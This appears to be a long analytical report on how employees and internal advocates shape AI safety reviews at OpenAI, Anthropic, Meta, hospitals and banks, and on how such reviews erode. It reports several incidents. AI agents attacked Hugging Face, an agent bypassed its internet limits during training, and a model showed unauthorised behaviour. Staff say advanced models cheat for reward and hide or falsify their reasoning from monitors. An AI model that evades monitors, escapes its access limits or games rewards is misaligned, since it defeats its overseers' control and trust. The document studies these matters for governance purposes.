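# How employees and internal advocates shape AI safety governance inside organisations

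## What is an AI safety review, and who inside an organisation can change it?

An AI safety review is a required check of an AI system's risks before an organisation trains the system further, lets its own staff use it or releases it. The people who run the review have some power to delay or stop that step. Companies that build AI hold such reviews, as do many hospitals, banks and government agencies that use AI.

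Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, usually set out their rules in a safety framework, a written policy that lists the risks the company tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a set level of danger. These policies now have some legal backing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, responds to a Californian statute and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. But the company still drafts the policy, appoints the reviewers and decides what to do about a bad result. Much therefore depends on internal actors, meaning anyone in the organisation who can affect a review, from a junior tester to a board member. Some of them are internal advocates, employees who press for safety work whether or not it is part of their job.

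### One model's path through a frontier AI company

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's development and release into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, staff train and test the model in an isolated environment. During internal deployment, employees use it for real work, and it can access the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. In external deployment, OpenAI releases it to customers and the public. Before moving to the next stage, the model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and the safeguards around it, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

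OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the detailed rules for release. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It applies only to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two danger levels, High and Critical. Staff first run automated tests and report the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a level, has not, or needs slower and deeper testing by human experts.

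If the model has reached the High or Critical level, the group reviews a Safeguards Report, which sets out how the harm could occur, which safeguard is meant to block each route, how well those safeguards performed in tests and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and propose other conditions. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. At the Critical level, the company must also halt further development until it has specified what would count as adequate.

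One example is Astra, a model that OpenAI was preparing for release in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had Critical ability in cyberattacks, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. By 1 September, OpenAI had gathered more evidence and, in *Path to Astra*, placed the model at the Critical level, the first it had put there. Work on Astra continued, but the finding meant that the model needed stronger safeguards.

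Most of the evidence in such a review comes from the company's own staff. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside assessors, who will see unreleased versions of models, source code and monitoring systems, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. This access gives the assessors evidence the public lacks, but it does not give them a vote.

Companies have tended to review the release of AI systems more closely than the stages before it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argued that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent, and proposed two new bodies to oversee it. Calling it absent was a slight overstatement even then, since OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already applied to some agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that only employees would use. The review before every stage goes further.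 In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed an even earlier check, calling for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI aspires for this documentation to amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence about a system's risks, as used in aviation and nuclear power.

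Other frontier AI companies have their own rules. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each policy handles risk in its own way, but METR found recurring parts, including a timetable for tests, conditions for halting development and a procedure for updating the policy.

### When a hospital or bank buys the tool

Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that reads patients' electronic records and warns of sepsis. A clinical department proposes it, the purchasing office collects the vendor's documents, and a review board decides whether staff may use the tool in patient care. The hospital did not build the model and cannot repeat its training, so it depends on what the vendor discloses and on whatever tests it can run on its own records.

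In *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science, eight of whom had an algorithm review board at their organisation. One health organisation required a regulatory expert, a biostatistician and an operational leader on its board. Some boards reviewed a tool at several points in its development and could send it back for improvement or let it proceed under conditions. One interviewee said the whole process took more than a year for a tool connected to electronic health records, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each.

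Banks move faster, perhaps because they have checked financial models for much longer. Both finance boards in the study reviewed every model, giving riskier ones more scrutiny. One could approve a low-risk model almost immediately and a complex model in two weeks to a month. Buyers had trouble with vendors, who follow no standard format for reporting on responsible AI (RAI), a common company term for work on fairness, privacy, safety and other harms. It was also unclear who would be liable if a purchased tool hurt someone.

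These interviews date from 2023. Hadley and colleagues sought out people likely to take part in responsible AI work, so ordinary practice is probably less consistent.

### Who holds which decision right

A decision right is the recognised authority to approve, block, waive or rewrite something. Advice is not a decision right, because the person who receives it may ignore it. If a release needs a committee's approval, it cannot go ahead until the committee acts, whereas a committee that can only block must act to stop it. A waiver lets one case go ahead without meeting the review's normal requirement, but a rewrite changes the requirement for every later case.

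OpenAI's two frameworks distribute these rights as follows.

| Internal actor | What they may do |
|---|---|
| Product team | Propose a release; no vote in the safety decision |
| Safety Advisory Group | Advise on release and on rule changes; demand deeper tests; decide whether a doubtful case falls under the Preparedness Framework |
| Legal and compliance staff | Run the process for updating the Frontier Governance Framework; the heads of both functions may propose changes |
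| Chief executive, or a person the chief executive names | Approve or refuse release; accept the remaining risk; appoint the advisory group; decide on changes to the Preparedness Framework |
| Board | Demand reports through its safety committee; reverse a decision or order a different course |

The chief executive holds most of the power. They can reject the advisory group's recommendation or decide without consulting the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The Preparedness Framework has no separate procedure for waivers, but the chief executive has little need for one because they can already overrule the reviewers and accept the remaining risk. The chief executive also has the final say on amendments to the framework, subject to the board. A chief executive who found a danger level inconvenient could therefore release a model over the group's objection or change the level. Either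 decision would stand unless the board stepped in to reverse it.

There is a case for letting one person decide, because somebody has to answer for the decision and a committee with a veto can delay a product for months without bearing the consequences. Four of the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed worked in organisations where one official could approve algorithms. The interviewees valued the speed and clear responsibility, but worried about conflicts of interest, overwork and one person's narrow knowledge. The study found that a committee was the preferred alternative.

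A committee's title also doesn't show whether the committee can make decisions or only advise. Of the eight boards in that study, five could decide whether a tool went ahead and three could only advise. Both finance boards decided by consensus. Of the four health boards, one decided by majority vote, one by unanimous vote and one through its co-chairs, while the fourth had no decision power.

Clout, the ability to change a decision, can come from formal rights, but also from being needed, informed, trusted or backed by others.

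### How a review weakens

Erosion is a loss in what a review can detect or stop that neither lower risk nor a better check justifies. It takes several forms:

- Abolition. The organisation ends the review or disbands the body that runs it.
- Narrower scope. The review continues but covers fewer systems or fewer kinds of harm. A new definition of "major release" can be enough.
- Less time. Testers get the same task and fewer days for it, so they skip the slow tests, which are often the ones that turn up surprises.
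- Lower thresholds. The organisation accepts weaker evidence of safety, or waits for a greater danger before it acts.
- Routine waivers. Managers grant exceptions so often that the exception becomes the usual path.
- Loss of staff. The rule survives but the people who could apply it have left or moved to other work.
- Automation without an equal check. Software takes over from human reviewers, and nobody tests whether it catches what they caught.

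Abolition is the easiest form of erosion to see, because the abolished committee disappears from the organisation chart. The other forms can leave the written policy almost unchanged, and loss of staff is especially hard to judge from outside. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary and so a weak source, reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team and gave its duties to other groups. That would be erosion only if the new groups test less well than the old team did.

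Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model, because frequent releases leave little time for slower methods. It relies on expert testing to check that the automated results are sound and to show what the automated tests miss. If the expert testing lapsed, OpenAI would still produce a Capabilities Report for each model, and the report might look much the same.

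### Erosion or legitimate revision?

Organisations have good reasons to change their reviews. A test may look for a danger that no longer exists, or take three weeks to find what a newer one finds in a day. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework on the ground that models were reaching danger levels it had mostly drawn up in 2023, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. A rewrite for that reason could make the rules stricter or looser. Three questions help to tell:

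1. Did the risk fall?
2. Did a better check replace the old one?
3. Did the organisation record its reasons when it made the change?

A change passes if the organisation wrote down its reasons at the time and can show either that the risk fell or that a better check replaced the old one. The record matters because people forget, leave, and come up with better reasons later. For example, OpenAI must publish its justification for any material change to its Frontier Governance Framework within 30 days. The published reason may be bad, but staff and outsiders can then challenge it.

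Whether the risk fell can depend on which risks are counted. Suppose a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework then allows the company to lower its own requirements, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that the company publicly acknowledges the change, and that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve less once the same ability is available elsewhere. But the total danger has still gone up, and if every company reasons this way, each release becomes a reason to relax safeguards further. On a strict reading of the test, the change fails because the risk did not fall and no better check was added. A manager who counts only the risk that the company itself adds would approve it. This difference may explain why people disagree about such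 a change.

In one invented case, a hospital has radiologists re-read 200 scans each quarter to catch an AI tool's errors. It wants to replace this check with software that compares all of the tool's readings with patients' later diagnoses. For six months it runs both methods and plants ten known errors in the records. The radiologists catch six and the software catches nine, including all six that the radiologists found. The board adopts the software, keeps a radiologist to investigate its alerts, and files the comparison with its decision. The change is acceptable because the risk from the tool is the same, the new check is better than the old one, and the reasons are on record.

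The second case is a frontier AI company that requires three weeks of outside testing for biological misuse before each release. After a competitor's launch, the chief executive exempts "minor updates" and lets the product team decide which updates are minor. Over the next year the team applies the label to seven of nine releases, including two that are markedly better at biology than the models they replace. Although the three-week requirement is still in the policy, the change fails because the risk rises, no other check replaces the lost testing, and the only record is a line in the minutes about "streamlining", which gives no reason that a critic could examine.

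An employee at that company who thinks the exemption is a mistake may have no decision right. She can still try to change the organisation from within, which the economist Albert Hirschman called voice, for instance by showing her manager the biology results. She can also leave, which Hirschman called exit.

If an employee's manager does nothing about her concern, she can escalate it internally to a senior executive, a compliance office, a hotline or the board. At OpenAI, any employee may report a suspected breach of the Preparedness Framework and ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation. 日本時事新聞 reports that any employee may also propose making an incident public, and that the advisory group decides if people disagree.

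Whistleblowing means disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, usually someone outside the organisation, such as a regulator or a journalist. Both escalation and whistleblowing carry a risk of retaliation, in which the organisation punishes the person who raised the concern, for example by dismissing them, demoting them or excluding them from meetings.

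## Which AI safety commitments have been kept, changed or dropped since 2023?

Since 2023, AI companies have made public promises about safety research, testing and pausing. Outsiders can compare those promises with what the companies later did, but it is much harder to find out whether employees affected the outcome. Evidence of employees' influence falls into three grades: documented, if a company record or a named person describes what insiders did and how it affected the decision; anonymously reported, if it rests on unnamed sources; and inferred, if only the timing or people's job roles suggest it.

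### OpenAI's computing pledge to the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem. The promise covered research rather than safety reviews, but reviewers need the methods such research produces.

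The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups, telling Bloomberg that this would integrate the work more deeply across the company. Leike, however, wrote on X that he had disagreed with the leadership about its priorities for quite some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

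Leike gave no figures, but Jeremy Kahn of Fortune (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, cited about six people who said the team never came close to 20% and that leadership repeatedly refused its requests. One said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. If OpenAI meant to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year, it had not missed a deadline by May 2024, but by then it had disbanded the team meant to use it.

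Anonymous sources reported the refused requests, but Leike described the dispute over priorities under his own name. The dispute is evidence of insiders losing. Having the chief scientist, Sutskever, as a leader did not save the team, though his standing had fallen after he joined the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023.

### OpenAI's 2025 rewrite of the Preparedness Framework

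In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) published a beta version of its first Preparedness Framework, which limited the development and release of models according to their level of risk. It also created the Preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI would look for dangerous abilities at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled. The writer first praised the framework but later withdrew most of that praise because the danger levels seemed too high. The 2023 version is therefore not an ideal standard for judging the later one.

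In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the doubling rule with automated tests of every covered model. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. That is a good reason for the change, because a model could have become more dangerous without triggering a test under the old rule. OpenAI also removed models' power to persuade people from the risks tracked in the 2023 framework, leaving it to the company's other policies.

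The most contested addition was the clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements in response to a rival's release. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* took it as a sign of growing competitive pressure. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the rewrite came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The switch to automated testing could help OpenAI catch more problems or release faster, so it doesn't show which motive mattered more.

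One central commitment survived: OpenAI still made safeguards a condition of going ahead with a dangerous model.

OpenAI's leadership had the final say on the framework's rewrite. The Safety Advisory Group's advice on it is not public, so any influence the group had is inferred from its role. At about the same time, twelve former employees supported a legal case against OpenAI over its restructuring, as Digital Watch notes. Their support shows that some former staff distrusted the company, but it is not evidence of who shaped the framework.

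### Meta's automated product reviews

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, changed how it reviews new features. For years its staff had assessed them for harm to privacy, harm to children and the spread of false or violent content, and product teams needed their approval before launch. According to internal documents described in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond, NPR, 2025), software would handle up to 90% of these assessments. The product team would fill in a questionnaire, usually get an instant decision with a list of requirements, and then confirm for itself that it had met them.

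Meta said it wanted to streamline decisions. It told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues. But according to the documents, Meta was also considering automating decisions about AI safety and risks to young people, which few people would consider low-risk.

Current and former Meta employees told NPR that the change would let more harm through. Most spoke anonymously, but Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said on the record that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly judge them on privacy. NPR found no sign that these objections altered the plan.

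We would need a side-by-side trial like the one in the invented hospital case to tell whether this was erosion, and NPR reported none. Software could well be more consistent than tired reviewers on routine changes. But the reviewers also had the power to refuse a launch, and a team that certifies its own compliance has much less reason to refuse.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy matched levels of ability with sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said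 that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when scaling outran the safety procedures.

Anthropic had already loosened parts of the policy before 2026, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In October 2024, it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had led teams to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness. The testers' experience seems to have shaped that change, though this is an inference.

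In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as an employee capable of stealing a model. It argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users bypassing a model's safeguards, and that a few thieves would add little to it. That may be right, but the company put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect the same month, so it narrowed the requirement just as it had to meet it.

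Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- The danger levels turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished.
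- Governments had moved slowly, and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

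Anthropic's argument relies throughout on competition. In the policy, it reasoned that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It admitted that this situation had "not yet arisen". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats. The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports.

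Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both involving what it calls highly capable models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If it has a significant lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it leads. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise covers a close race against a rival that lacks such measures, when the commercial pressure to continue would be greatest.

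In exchange, Anthropic took on a new duty to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review of some reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to choose the board, must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' systems.

Anthropic recorded its reasons for the change, which meets one part of the test for a legitimate revision. However, the danger had not fallen, and the new Risk Reports serve a different purpose from the old pledge. They may reveal more about a model than the earlier policy did, but they don't oblige anyone to stop work, so the company's commitments lost some of their power to halt it.

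Anthropic's defence is strongest on the most demanding security measures, because a promise that nobody can keep is of little use. It is weaker on pausing, because a company can always pause alone. It cannot by itself make its rivals pause too, and it has to weigh that against the risk it adds by continuing. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust safety promises from any AI company.

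The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. One board member publicly defended the new version, arguing against "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The roles of directors and executives are therefore documented, but the public record does not show whether other employees pushed for or against the new version. The changelog in the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions after 3.0.

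### When the companies held work back

Five months after Anthropic gave up its pledge, the companies began to pause anyway.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the slowdown to a July attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence about Astra's cyberattack abilities. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) connects the pause to the July attack, but OpenAI stressed to Axios that the new measures were not simply a reaction to it.

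OpenAI's slowdown of Astra looks at least partly like a commitment kept, because the rule for Critical models also applies during development. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra, and on 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

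The documented insider influence in this case came from people doing their jobs. OpenAI's experts assessed Astra, and their assessment triggered a rule. There is no public information on whether anyone had to fight for the pause.

The second pause came in September, after an agent in a training run got round the limits on its internet access. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the company stopped that run permanently. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed a fix and tested the system further.

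Employees stopped the run by hand, about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. The run should have stopped automatically, and when it didn't, there was confusion over whether anyone should stop it. In August, OpenAI had announced a stricter expectation for its most serious alerts, that staff should pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert was one of those, staff kept the commitment, but late. Their role in stopping the run is documented, while their role in the wider pause is inferred.

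IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, citing OpenAI's later account, reports that the wider stop lasted 11 days. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), published on 17 November, says training had only recently resumed, after OpenAI cut the models off from the internet. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless some work restarted much later than the rest.

On 28 September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the model. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributes the decision to concerns "voiced by its researchers". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI never released the version and brought out GPT-6.2 Astra instead seven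 weeks later.

GPT-6.1 is the case with the clearest link between employees' concerns and a changed decision. A named manager explained the decision, and the Associated Press traced it to researchers, so their influence is documented in broad terms. It is still unclear who raised the concerns, whether any executive resisted, or whether the usual tests would have blocked the model if no one had spoken up.

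Anthropic also held work back. It paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the company later tightened its rules for testing models and temporarily suspended some tests that gave them internet access. So far as the public record shows, the two remaining promises to delay did not cover any of this, and Anthropic appears to have made these pauses voluntarily. Any staff influence is inferred from the fact that somebody inside had to find the problems.

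### The dispute over unreleased models

By November the argument had moved on to unreleased models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Another option was to keep the strongest models inside the companies.

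The sources gave technical reasons for their fears. More capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning. Researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers to monitor it, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid this reasoning or wrote a misleading version. Some employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought their leaders did not realise how severe the risks had become.

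OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Anthropic's first point is a real objection to keeping models in-house, since employees would give such a model access to the company's systems and fewer outsiders would examine it. But neither company addressed the charge about profit in its reply, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that Axios had printed no answer to it from the executives.

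This evidence comes from two dozen anonymous sources. That is a lot for a story of this kind, and it is good evidence that a dispute exists. It is much weaker evidence of what most employees think, because people who are worried have more reason to talk to a reporter.

Two days before the article, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made a related public proposal to limit the progress of the most powerful systems until people could reliably control them, and Altman praised it. After the article, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that the public deserved to hear directly from the employees. But as of 24 November, according to Exame, neither company had announced a general halt to training or releases. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra a week earlier, and the day before the article it began offering a conversational version of another new model in ChatGPT. Both were separate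 from the unreleased models in the dispute.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

OpenAI's decisions in September show how hard it is to identify why a company acts cautiously. An agent got past its restrictions on 20 September, and the company paused training within days. On 28 September it held back GPT-6.1 because of its researchers' concerns, a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington. Altman had also joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. The incident, the researchers' concerns and the wish to look responsible before the meeting could each explain OpenAI's caution, and outsiders cannot separate their effects.

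These causes also affect one another. Employees often discover incidents, which then give them evidence for concerns they had already raised. Competition affects how much a company loses by delaying, so the same objection may succeed when the company is ahead and fail when it is behind. Government pressure works in both directions. California, New York and the European Union now require companies to publish safety frameworks, but Anthropic says the wider political climate has turned against regulation.

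Companies' own accounts are only partly helpful. A company that gives way to its staff may prefer to present the result as its own judgment, and one that loosens a rule has an interest in blaming its rivals. Leaks are also biased, because employees who lose an internal argument have more reason to call a journalist than those who win. The public record therefore probably overstates how often employees lose, though nobody can say by how much.

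Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its pledge in February 2026. Competition had hardly eased by August, when the company paused some of its training environments, so something else must have changed. The summer's security incidents are the most plausible explanation, but staff opinion may have changed too. Andrew Curran, an AI commentator quoted by IBTimes UK, said attitudes among people he knew at the companies shifted in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. If he is right, employees were already worried and the attack gave managers a reason to listen. However, this is one person's impression and therefore weak evidence.

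Better evidence would be a dated record of what management planned, what an employee objected to and how the plan then changed, preferably with no incident in between. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 is the closest case, but it came only eight days after the training incident.

| Case | Original commitment | Outcome | Who decided | Stated reason | Evidence that insiders affected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
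| Superalignment, 2023–24 | 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023 | Dropped: OpenAI disbanded the team | OpenAI's leadership | Integrate the work across research | Documented objections, which failed; refused requests anonymously reported |
| Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Tests at each doubling of training compute; limits by risk level | Changed: automated tests, narrower scope, clause on rivals | OpenAI's leadership | Models now improve between major training runs | Inferred from the advisory group's role |
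| Meta's product reviews, 2025 | Human approval before launch | Changed: software to handle up to 90% | Meta's management | Streamline low-risk decisions | Objections documented and anonymously reported; no known effect |
| Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, February 2026 | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Dropped, except in two situations | Anthropic's board, on a proposal from the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Unclear thresholds, competition, slow governments | Documented for directors and executives; none public for other staff |
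| OpenAI's August 2026 pause | Safeguards during development at the Critical level | Largely kept | OpenAI; no named person | Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities | Documented: experts' assessment activated the rule |
| OpenAI's September 2026 pause | Stop serious alerts that staff cannot clear in 30 minutes | Apparently kept, but late | Staff stopped the run; OpenAI paused the rest | Gap in network controls | Documented for the run; inferred for the wider pause |
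| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release only with adequate safeguards | Kept: OpenAI withheld it and later released 6.2 | OpenAI; its head of safety systems explained it | Unauthorised behaviour | Documented in outline: researchers raised concerns |
| Anthropic's training environments, 2026 | No known binding promise | Paused for several weeks | Anthropic; no named person | Alignment and security | Inferred |

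## Why do safety reviews weaken when nobody decides to abolish them?

Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause had a date, a document and board approval. Safety reviews usually weaken in ways that leave less of a record. A tester skips a slow test because the launch is days away, a manager accepts a result slightly worse than the last one, and nobody replaces the colleague who maintained the test software. Each choice can be sensible on its own, and researchers who study accidents and organisations have worked out how such choices add up.

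### Drift under cost and workload pressure

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, gave one of the best-known accounts in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's daily work as a point moving inside a space with three boundaries. Past the first, the organisation goes broke; past the second, staff have more work than they can bear; and past the third, the work is no longer safe and an accident can follow.

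The point moves because people constantly vary how they do their jobs. Managers push it away from the first boundary by asking for cheaper and faster work, and staff push it away from the second by finding easier ways to do the same task. Both tend to push it towards the third, the safety boundary. People feel cost and fatigue every day, but they often can't tell where the safety boundary is until they have crossed it.

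Extra layers of protection make that boundary even harder to see. If a company has four checks and a team skips one, usually nothing happens, because the other three still work. The team concludes that the check was unnecessary. Another team may have reached the same conclusion about a different check, and neither knows about the other. Rasmussen cited the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. The people who designed the ship, ran the harbour, loaded the vehicles and set the timetable each made decisions that suited their own work, and none could see how those decisions would combine.

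The same could happen at an AI company whose testers have ten days for each model. The company moves a launch earlier, leaving the testers eight days, so they save time by reusing questions from the previous model. The monitoring team, tired of false alarms, makes its alerts less sensitive. An insider could notice this early by comparing the written procedure with what people did. They could check whether testers spent the planned hours, which tests they reused, and which reviews began after the company had announced a launch date.

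Rasmussen doubted that safety campaigns were enough, because they counter the cost pressure only while somebody keeps them going. He preferred to make the boundary visible and teach people to recognise it. For an AI review, that could mean setting a minimum testing period, so that the release date moves if testing starts late, and requiring staff to tell one designated person about every cut to the checks.

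### Twenty releases without an accident

A clean safety record is weak evidence that a company is still far from the limit of safe operation. Suppose a company drops one review, which adds an independent 1% chance of a serious accident to each release. The chance of getting through 20 releases without such an accident is 0.99 to the power 20, or about 82%. If 100 companies did this, about 82 would have a clean record, and their managers could cite 20 successful releases as proof that the review had been a waste of time.

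A record of 20 clean releases is much weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose a manager starts out thinking it equally likely that skipping the review is harmless or that it adds the 1% risk per release. If accidents have no other cause, a clean record is certain in the first case and 82% likely in the second. After 20 clean releases, the probability that skipping is dangerous has fallen only from 50% to 0.82/(1 + 0.82), or 45%. The company would need about 300 clean releases to rule out a 1% risk with 95% confidence. Even a 10% risk per release would leave a 12% chance of 20 clean releases.

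Skipping safety reviews can also look profitable when it loses money on average. If each skipped review saves $2 million but adds a 1% chance of a $1 billion accident, the company loses an average of $8 million per release. Yet it has an 82% chance of completing 20 releases without an accident, which would leave it $40 million ahead and make cutting the reviews look like a good decision by the manager responsible.

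Near misses, events that could have become accidents but didn't, would give the manager far more evidence. For example, an agent might break out of its test environment and then hit a network block. Suppose near misses occur in 10% of releases if the missing review mattered and in 2% if it didn't, with at most one near miss or accident per release. The manager's estimate then depends heavily on what staff recorded.

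| Record over 20 releases | Probability that skipping the review is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Before any releases | 50% |
| No accidents; nobody recorded near misses | 45% |
| No accidents and no near misses | 13% |
| No accidents, but three near misses | 96% |

The same data could therefore justify dropping a useless review or restoring a useful one. But the calculation is valid only if the risk stays constant and staff notice the near misses. Each new AI model may be more capable than the last, so 20 safe releases of less capable models are weaker evidence about the next one. Near misses may also become harder to notice. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. She doubted that there would be another warning as clear, because future groups of agents could hide their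 tracks better and companies could play down what happened.

People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked participants to decide whether to keep driving a Mars rover when a storm might damage it. Those who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to keep driving. They seem to have treated lucky escapes as evidence that the danger was small.

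### How warning signs become normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how a whole organisation can gradually come to accept results it would once have treated as faults, even while following its own rules. She called this the normalisation of deviance.

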